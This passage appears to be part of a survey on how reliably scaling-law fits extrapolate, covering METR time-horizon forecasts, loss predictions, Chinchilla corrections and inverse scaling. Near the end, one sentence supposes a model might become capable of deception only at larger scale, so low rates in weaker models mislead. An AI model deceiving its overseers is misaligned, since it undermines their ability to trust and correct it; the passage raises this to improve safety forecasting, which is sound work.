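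That number overstates the uncertainty for some forecasts, because it measures the horizontal gap between two curves that are nearly flat by then. The vertical gap is about a factor of two, with all the fits within 1% of the optimum predicting a loss between 0.120 and 0.239. The vertical gap matters for forecasting the failure rate of a particular future model, while the horizontal gap matters for forecasting when a quantity will cross a threshold, as in the safety frameworks described earlier.

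To find the edges of that band, Mlodozeniec and Frei need to be sure that no good fit lies outside it. An ordinary search can't give that assurance, because it only reports the fits it happens to find. Their method, called branch and bound, eliminates whole regions of parameter values at once:

1. They rewrite the curve so that each parameter pushes in a known direction. The term A·x^(−α), where α is the exponent, becomes C·r^s, with r = e^(−α), C the value of the term at the smallest measured scale, and s the logarithm of the scale relative to that smallest one. Raising E, C or r can then only raise the prediction at a measured point.
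2. They take a box of parameter values, with a lower and an upper limit for each. The lowest corner gives the lowest prediction that any fit in the box can make at each point, and the highest corner gives the highest.
3. Where a measurement falls outside those two predictions, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the remaining distance. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable misses gives a mismatch that no fit in the box can beat.
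4. If this minimum is already worse than the best known fit by more than the chosen tolerance, they discard the box. Otherwise they cut it in half and test both halves.
5. To find the top of the band at a future scale, they always examine the box with the highest possible prediction there. The search stops when that box contains only fits within the tolerance (plus a small allowance). A mirrored search gives the bottom.

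The result is a guarantee over the chosen search region. For the three-parameter curve, each edge took under a minute at each scale.

Their second demonstration fits the five-parameter curve described earlier to real validation losses (the loss on text kept out of training). The data come from four published collections of 81 to 149 runs, including those behind Chinchilla and Llama 3. The researchers searched for fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection, in the compute needed to reach the same loss. A guaranteed band for five parameters would have taken too much computation, so they found these extremes by ordinary search, and the true gaps are at least this wide.

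Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure's fits had a mismatch 2% to 180% above the true minimum, and a poor fit is easy to equal. As a rough guide, the usual 95% region for least squares with this many independent points and five parameters would include fits up to about 8% to 15% above the minimum. The data therefore allow the whole gap when the procedure's fit is near the 2% end, but a better search would close part of it near the 180% end. The synthetic example instead understates the spread, because its 1% tolerance is far stricter than the noise justifies. With ten points and three parameters, the same rule would include fits with almost three times the minimum mismatch.

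The analysis treats each measured loss as exact, although another random seed would have given slightly different points and a different band. Mlodozeniec and Frei built the synthetic data to be ambiguous, so the 74.6-fold gap shows that such gaps are possible but is little evidence of how common they are. All the real data are validation losses, which are much less noisy than most safety measurements and come from many more runs.

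The guarantee also depends on the functional form being right. The synthetic points came from a curve with no floor, whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. At 300 times the training range, that curve gives a loss of 0.045, but the guaranteed band starts at 0.120, so every near-best fit predicts more than 2.5 times the true value.

### Where small models stop being informative

Lourie and colleagues trained language models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, fitted a five-parameter curve to their losses, and checked it on models of up to 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit. The forecasts were good. At 268 million parameters, the mean squared error was 0.00002, or a typical miss of about 0.004 bits per character.

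This accuracy depended on heavy tuning. At each size, Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and kept the best. With 4 combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

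Errors from poor tuning are worse than ordinary scatter because they always raise the loss. If the same tuning effort leaves small models further above their lowest achievable loss than large ones, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast too optimistic. The prediction interval does not account for this, because a bias that changes smoothly with model size can leave the residuals small. A safety evaluation could be biased in the same way if its prompts or probes suited larger models better.

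Good tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues compared independent estimates of the curve, each from a different sample of 128 runs at 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales, because their floors (the loss at which each curve levels off) varied widely. Far enough out, the power-law terms are close to zero and the forecast is essentially the estimated floor. Measurements taken while the loss is still falling steeply contain little information about where it will level off.

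The same problem affected a comparison between two designs: "pre-norm", which rescales a model's internal values before each processing block, and "post-norm", which rescales them after. Lourie and colleagues fitted both designs using models with 4 and 34 million parameters, then checked the fits at 134 million. The fits predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, at sizes beyond any tested, if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the held-out test could not show which long-range forecast to believe. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune.

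## How many different curves fit the same points?

Agreeing on the form of an equation still leaves uncertainty about its exponent or floor. Often the form is uncertain too, because several forms fit the same measurements. The table lists the forms that researchers fit most often, written for an error y that falls as the scale x grows.

| Form | Equation | Shape on a log-log plot | Far beyond the data |
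|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | A·x^(−b) | straight line | keeps falling by the same factor per decade |
| Power law with a floor | E + A·x^(−b) | flattens | levels off at E |
| Logarithm | c − k·log10(x) | steepens | reaches zero, then turns negative |
| S-curve | L + (U − L)/(1 + (x/x0)^k) | flat, falling, flat | levels off at L |
| Broken power law | A·x^(−b)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f) | two straight pieces | follows the second piece |

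In the S-curve, U and L are the upper and lower levels, x0 is the scale where the curve is halfway between them, and k sets its steepness. The broken power law has an exponent of b well below the scale d and b + c well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) proposed the broken form, with a floor and any number of breaks. The form can describe a quantity that rises and then falls, because c can have the opposite sign to b. But each break adds three parameters, and with a floor and one break the form has six, which is more than five models can determine.

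The five curves below are an invented example of how far apart these forms can end up. They all start at an error of 40% and reach 20% at x = 100.

| Curve | x = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4·x^(−0.15) | 40% | 28% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 + 0.3·x^(−0.24) | 40% | 27% | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.4 − 0.1·log10(x) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.15 + 0.35/(1 + (x/4.75)^0.59) | 40% | 29% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
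| Exponent 0.15 up to x = 100, then 0.45 | 40% | 28% | 20% | 7% | 2.5% |

At x = 10, the five curves lie within three percentage points of each other. The standard error there is 2.2 points with 400 test items, so a test of that size has little chance of distinguishing them. At x = 10,000, the forecasts range from 0% to 15%. The last curve matches the plain power law exactly over the measured range because its break comes at the final point, so no statistical method can detect the break from these data.

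Limits such as zero error or perfect accuracy rule out some of these forms in the long run, but they don't determine where the curve will bend.

### Penalties for extra parameters

A more flexible form matches the data at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so the size of the residuals alone favours complicated curves. Two standard scores charge for each parameter. For a least-squares fit they are

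AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of fitted parameters, counting the noise level as one. AIC stands for Akaike information criterion and BIC for Bayesian information criterion. The researcher computes the score for each form and prefers the form with the lowest score. BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when there are eight or more points.

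Both scores come from approximations that need plenty of data. The usual small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC. For a power law fitted to five models, k is 3 and the correction is 24. Adding a floor raises k to 4 and makes the denominator zero, so corrected AIC cannot be used to assess a floor with five models.

The larger problem is that, apart from the penalty for extra parameters, both scores depend only on how well a curve matches the measured points. The logarithmic error curve used earlier falls from 0.5 to 0.3 between x = 1 and x = 100, and a power law fits it with an R² of 0.994. The two curves have the same number of parameters, so the penalties cancel. With 6% noise in each of the five measurements, roughly what 400 test items give, the true logarithmic curve has an average AIC advantage of only 0.26. Statisticians usually treat a difference below about 2 as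 negligible and one of 10 as strong. Reaching 10 would take about 16,000 test items for each model, even with no variation between training runs.

A single measurement at x = 10,000 would be far more informative, because the power law's forecast there is nearly twice the true error. The gap is more than four standard errors, even allowing for uncertainty in the fitted line.

### Testing a curve on data left out of the fit

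Cross-validation fits each functional form to part of the data and scores its predictions for the rest. If the researcher leaves out points at random, most of them have neighbours on both sides, so the score mainly measures interpolation, and every curve in the table above would score well.

Leaving out the largest scales is a better test for forecasting, but it removes the models that matter most to the forecast from the fit. It also tests the curve only as far as the largest existing model. Lourie and colleagues' two fits for pre-norm and post-norm both passed such a test, then gave different predictions about which design would perform better at larger sizes.

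So a held-out test can reject a form, but the choice among the forms that pass depends on reasons from outside the fit. The practical effect of that choice is easiest to see where many people have fitted different curves to the same public data and those curves have since been checked against newer models.

### METR's time horizon

That case concerns a capability: how long a software task an AI can complete. No safety quantity has had as many independent refits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the measure. From January to November 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a skilled person from seconds to about 30 hours.

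The measurement has two stages, each with its own functional form. In the first, METR assigns each task a human time t, usually the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. An AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits an S-curve to its chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitted h is the AI's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, so an AI may finish a task of that length in far less time.

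In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date. Because the date axis is linear, a straight line means exponential growth. METR's fit had an R² of 0.98 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the choice of curve in its FAQ, saying that for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line in hours.

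### Four trajectories through the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) replaced the two stages with one statistical model. The model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, as exam designers do for students and questions, and estimates them all together. Ability can follow one of four curves over time: linear, quadratic, power-law or saturating. Because difficulty is on the scale of log human time, a linear rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic rise means the doubling time keeps shrinking. The power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and the saturating curve has a ceiling.

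Moss compared the four models with a leave-one-out score, the total log probability that each model assigns to observations left out of its fit. The scores differed by at most about six points and the models were almost equally well calibrated, but their forecasts differed much more. The table gives 95% intervals for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. Forecasters at the AI Futures project have associated a 125-year horizon with an AI that can fully automate coding.

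| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 – May 2029 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 – October 2028 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 – January 2029 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each interval depends on its curve being right. The linear interval is two years and four months wide, which seems reasonable for a forecast five years or more ahead. Someone with no preference between the linear and quadratic curves would need an interval from mid-2028 to late 2033, and even that would not allow for a possible ceiling.

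A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that the other curves would probably fit the early years badly. The researcher expected the linear curve and a slightly faster power law to do best. Moss then refitted the curves with the older models included, and the largest difference between the scores shrank to about three points. The longer record also showed a kink around mid-2024 that no smooth curve fits well. Moss prefers the recent data for forecasting. That choice is defensible, but it discards most of the evidence about whether the slope stays constant.

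*METR Time Horizons* treats that kink as a real change of slope, a broken exponential, with growth rising from roughly threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold since. It predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested several other measures of capability for a similar break. Three showed an acceleration. A fourth, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not, but it has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so the test had limited power to detect an acceleration.

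### A hyperbola and an S-curve

Two other curves went to opposite extremes. If a technology improves at a rate proportional to its level, dH/dt = kH, the result is an exponential. If progress speeds itself up so that dH/dt = kH², the solution is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. The general version is

H = C/(t_s − t)^q

where t_s is that date and q sets how suddenly the curve shoots up. Soon after METR published its estimate for GPT-5, an analyst fitted this curve to the horizons and found a much smaller squared error than for the exponential. With q = 1, the horizon would become infinite in November 2025. With q = 2 the date was May 2026, and with q = 3 it was November 2026.

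The comparison was flawed because the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both errors on the original scale. A fit to logarithms minimises proportional errors, so it can miss the largest horizons by many minutes. A second analyst checked the code and refitted both curves to the horizons themselves. The total squared error of the exponential fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2 (0.209). The hyperbola also did much worse when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The first analyst accepted the correction and marked the post accordingly.

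Even in the corrected comparison, other curves appeared to fit about as well as the exponential. A double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, looked almost identical over the data but predicted much faster growth. An S-shaped curve fitted equally well by eye but predicted much slower growth.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued for the S-curve. They fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and dated its inflection point to 6 June 2025, after which the curve's growth in hours slows. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

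This comparison has the same flaw as the one for the hyperbola, because METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Fitting in minutes also makes the early models nearly irrelevant, because a horizon of a few seconds cannot produce a large error. The bend therefore depends mostly on the newest models, and only three of the 15 models came out after the inflection date.

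An S-curve of this type is at exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve passes close to the observed values. The ceiling therefore has to be less than about twice GPT-5's horizon, or four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve that multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The first had its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving, and it flattens when they stop. This mechanism is plausible. If it is right, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough comes, and we cannot determine that from past horizons. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential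 forecast is, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

On S-curves, METR says that it has seen no sign of a slowdown and that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data can therefore produce very different fitted ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust any particular fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists, because an S-curve still far below its inflection point would produce the same data.

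In a post on the limits of the time-horizon measure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) accepts that the doubling time has to shrink at some point, making growth faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite time horizon. The available data give little indication of how fast it will shrink, and in the AI Futures model this one parameter can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa stands by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, and by the 2030 date it implied for a horizon of 167 working hours.

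### The fit inside each point

Every point on the trend line comes from a curve fit. METR's Alexander Barry (2026) tried eleven other ways of fitting success against task length for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model whose horizon METR had estimated at about 12 hours. Reasonable choices changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

One of Barry's experiments shows how the choice of curve can let results on short tasks distort the estimate for long ones. He edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edit only improved its results. The standard S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

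The 80% horizon depends even more on the form of the fitted curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes and Moss estimated 0.8 minutes, because his model allows tasks of equal length to differ widely in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR used a definition similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated noise in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

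Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can only rise, and fitted one curve for all 26 AIs. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

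They chose between the forms by held-out prediction, splitting the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both of their models beat the straight-line version on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the forms gave almost the same success curves for the most capable AIs. Held-out testing therefore helped identify the better form where tasks were plentiful, but it hardly helped at the upper end, where forecasts begin.

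Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their fits don't use release dates. Their estimates of AI ability, once rescaled to match METR's horizons, agreed with them with an R² of 0.996. They warn about tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the 228-task suite. The conversion between human time and difficulty could have another flat stretch there, or a steep one, which would make a horizon in hours rise quickly or slowly for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress.

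The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Errors in the human times would change the slope if they grew with task length. METR may have introduced such a bias by giving harder tasks to stronger people, but this has not been tested.

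### What newer models did to the forecasts

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast Cotra made in January 2026. She extended the 2019–2025 trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, and got a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, to allow for a faster recent pace, and her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

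By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update published on 20 November that uses a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main result, which is that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is around 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

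The table compares this result, taken as 40 hours, with the value each curve implied. The figures for Moss's linear and quadratic curves are rough estimates, worked back from the average dates when those curves reach one month. Those dates match a one-month threshold of 730 hours, the length of a calendar month.

| Curve | Implied for 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential at the 2019–2025 pace | a little under 20 hours by year's end | too low |
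| Moss, linear ability | about 20 hours in November | low by a factor of two |
| Moss, quadratic ability | about 45 hours in November | close |
| Moss, saturating ability | a ceiling, usually below one month | still possible |
| Hyperbola with q = 1, 2 or 3 | infinite by mid-November | wrong |
| Single S-curve | never above about 4.5 hours | wrong |
| Product of two S-curves | levelling off after mid-2026 | no sign of it by November |

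The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Ge and colleagues dated their preprint 9 February 2026, and METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. Even the lower end of that model's interval was above the curve's ceiling. The hyperbolas have also failed, because the dates when they predicted an infinite horizon have passed and the horizon is still finite. Larger values of q put that date in 2027 or later, so those curves remain untested.

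Time horizons have kept growing roughly exponentially, but at nearly twice the rate of the original fit. At the current pace, models would reach a horizon of 167 working hours around the middle of 2027, about three years before the date Kwa defended. The original fit's R² of 0.98 over six years did not indicate that the slope would change.

It is too early to prefer the quadratic. METR's estimates have been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, which covers both of Moss's forecasts, and the November figure comes from a new set of tasks. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, the new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, but those intervals were wide. The trend is also limited to tasks that a program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new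 AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The linear and quadratic curves will soon be easier to tell apart. In November 2027 the quadratic curve reaches 730 hours and the linear curve about 150, a fivefold gap, larger than the usual measurement error. To test which curve fits better, METR will need tasks that take people several weeks and reliable human times for them.

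## How have extrapolated fits fared when larger models were tested?

Several of the curves fitted to METR's time horizons failed within a year. Forecasts of pretraining loss (the loss on ordinary text before any later training) have been much more accurate, and some were within 1% after extrapolating more than a hundredfold in compute. Forecasts of scores on particular tasks have often failed. Most safety quantities resemble task scores more than loss, because they also depend on a particular set of prompts and a rule for marking the answers.

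### Loss forecasts that came true

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI measured this loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models, each trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at its partial results. In the published plot, GPT-4 lies almost exactly on the curve. OpenAI gave no figure for the error, and it published the forecast only after it knew the outcome.

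Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has since registered forecasts before seeing the results. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's documentation for one model in its Delphi suite, describes the most accurate forecast. A fit that used 300 times less compute than the largest Delphi model predicted that model's final loss to within 0.2%. The model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens (words or word-pieces), using 10^23 arithmetic operations.

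Particle physicists have had similar results with models of their own data. *Predict before you train* (2026) trained models at 136 combinations of size and compute, trying several learning rates and random seeds for each and keeping the best run. It fitted a curve to these results and then trained five more models, the largest with 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The curve's predictions for the five models were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

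Stating errors as percentages of the loss makes these forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because much of the loss is a floor that no model can get below. Marin's formula for a later run sets that floor at 1.5. *Meta Models* (2026) checked the formula's predictions at 14 points during training and found an average miss of 0.0576. That is 2.6% of the loss at the last of those points, which was 2.25, but nearly 8% of the part above the floor. The run crashed about 15% of the way through, so the forecast of its final loss was never tested.

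*Meta Models* also tested a rival method, a neural network that learns to predict training curves. Its average error was 0.0216, but its inputs included the first five evaluations of the large run as well as the smaller runs. Without those five evaluations, its error rose to 0.0788, worse than that of Marin's formula, so its accuracy evidently depended on early measurements of the large model.

In spring 2026, Marin trained a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token, after registering a forecast loss of 2.252. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the run reached a lower loss than forecast. A model that turns out stronger than predicted is good news for its developer, but it is the more worrying kind of error for a safety team that relies on such forecasts.

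A forecast can be very accurate even if the data did not determine a single curve. For the Delphi runs and three other collections, Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits whose estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed at least 14-fold.

### Two corrections to the compute-optimal exponents

Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found power laws for loss that in some cases held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They used these laws to work out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. Training compute C is roughly 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so if the best model size grows as C^a, the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues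 at DeepMind fitted more than 400 runs and got about 0.5.

These exponents imply very different uses of 100 times the compute. Under the first, the model should be 29 times larger and train on 3.5 times the data, while under the second, both should increase tenfold. Developers had been following the first. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher and beat it on nearly every test.

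Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result on a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run. Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced both results and found this explanation mostly wrong. As Lourie and colleagues recount, the discrepancy came from three other choices: which parameters to count, how long to warm up the learning rate, and whether to tune the settings separately at each scale.

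All three affect small models more than large ones. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the embeddings make up about 31% of the parameters in the smallest version and 5% in the largest. Leaving them out therefore makes small models look smaller than they are, and model size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does. A long warm-up has a similar effect, because it uses up much of a short run and hardly any of a long one. Neither error would have shown up as scatter around the fitted line. (Counting may matter less than tuning. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters on well-tuned models, and each gave a reasonable fit.)

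The second study needed a correction too. One of its three methods was the five-parameter fit that later became standard. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) repeated that fit on data recovered from a published chart and got different parameters. It also found that the original confidence intervals were far too narrow, with the exponent *a* between 0.454 and 0.455. Intervals that tight would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably used fewer than 500. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, theirs were probably at least 35 times too narrow.

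The search routine had stopped before reaching the best fit, which explains both problems. Refits to resampled data also stopped early, close to where they had started, so their results were far too similar. The main conclusion survived the correction. At Chinchilla's budget, the corrected fit is consistent with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used, whereas the original fit implied several times more. Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods had already indicated that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates.

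Neither correction overturned the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with compute. Both concerned quantities derived from the fit, which are much more sensitive to small biases. A safety team that uses a fit to decide how many labels to buy, or to predict when a model will cross a threshold, also relies on derived quantities.

### Why task scores are harder to predict

A model's loss is an average over a vast number of small predictions, while a task score counts right answers to particular questions. A common approach is to predict the loss first and then the score from the loss, using

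y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss on some held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted. If this form is right, plotting the score against e^(c·x) gives a straight line.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, grouped 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' earlier study according to the shape of their scaling trends. The models in that study had up to 6.9 billion parameters. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably.

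The other 28 failed in different ways. On some tasks, scores were non-monotonic, changing direction as loss fell. Others were trendless, with no visible relation between score and loss. On "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed low and then rose steeply, so the rise was hard to predict from the small models. On other tasks, scores consistently got worse as loss fell, or improved but were too noisy for a fitted line to be of much use.

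The 39% is the share of tasks whose measured scores lie close to the expected form, not the success rate of forecasts. Scores on some of those tasks would still depart from that form at larger scales, while other tasks can look trendless only because every model tested was too weak for them. The figure comes from one set of models, and Lourie and colleagues leave open whether better methods would raise it. It is still a strong reason not to assume that a new task will scale smoothly, since the 46 tasks include many widely used benchmarks.

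Their second experiment kept the same models and task scores but changed the text used to measure loss. Some of the models had trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same line relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage. But the C4 models appeared to do much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss when it was measured on computer code.

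The likely reason is that models trained on filtered web pages predict code badly. Measuring loss on code moves their points towards higher loss without changing their HellaSwag scores, so they appear to score well for their loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on code. Someone choosing training data from these plots would have picked a different dataset depending on the text used to measure loss, which few readers would think to question.

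The shape of a trend can also depend on how the experiment was set up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and one by Magnusson and colleagues, and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the trend was non-monotonic in Gadre's study but clean in Magnusson's. Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in Magnusson's data because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend was visible over Gadre's wider range.

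### Making a task score smoother

Part of the difficulty comes from how a task converts probabilities into scores. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10%, but a wrong answer still has 30%, its accuracy on that question remains zero. On several of Marin's tests, accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 operations even while the probabilities improve steadily. Marin therefore fits its curve to the probabilities and converts them to accuracy with a separate S-curve, fitted to models from other developers. This conversion adds the assumption that the new model will follow the same S-curve as those models.

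OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The average of −log(pass rate) roughly followed a power law, where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI's report shows an accurate prediction for one group and says the predictions for four others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The predictions were mostly successful, but they applied to problems that the small models could already solve some of the time.

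### Inverse scaling that turned around

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In one of the 11 winning tasks, hindsight neglect, the model has to say whether taking a bet was a good decision. The worked examples in the prompt all describe good bets that won or bad bets that lost, but the final question describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. Small models mostly guessed, while larger ones picked up the misleading pattern and judged the bet by its outcome.

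In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues then ran the 11 tasks on larger models, trained with five times the compute of those in the contest. Scores still fell steadily on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again, forming a U shape, and on the last they rose throughout. Wei and colleagues attribute the U shape to an easier, misleading task within each of the six. They suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do the misleading task, while the largest can ignore it and do the intended one. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on hindsight neglect as well.

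A line fitted to the contest's models would have predicted further decline on all of these tasks. On the U-shaped ones, it would have been wrong about the direction of change within less than a tenfold increase in compute. A trend in a misbehaviour rate could also reverse, whether it was rising or falling. For example, if a model has to be fairly capable before it can carry out some kind of deception, a low and falling rate among weaker models is little evidence about the rate in stronger ones.

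### Better recipes move the line

So far the larger model has differed from the smaller ones mainly in size. In practice developers also keep changing their recipes.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined benchmark scores with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A scaling fit may therefore give the correct figure for today and still not predict when somebody will reach the capability.

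Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured part of this directly. They trained small models with different combinations of the public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and better model design helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The combined gain is about 44 times over six years, or a little under a doubling each year. This is far slower than Epoch AI's estimate, but it covers only pretraining, on small models, with published methods. A fit that holds the architecture fixed can therefore still miss the effect of better data, which was the larger source of progress.

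If every improvement multiplied the value of compute by the same factor at all scales, it would shift the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope, and the old exponent would remain useful, but this isn't guaranteed. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, since a large model has room to learn from nearly everything. They add that many advances in model design mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible.

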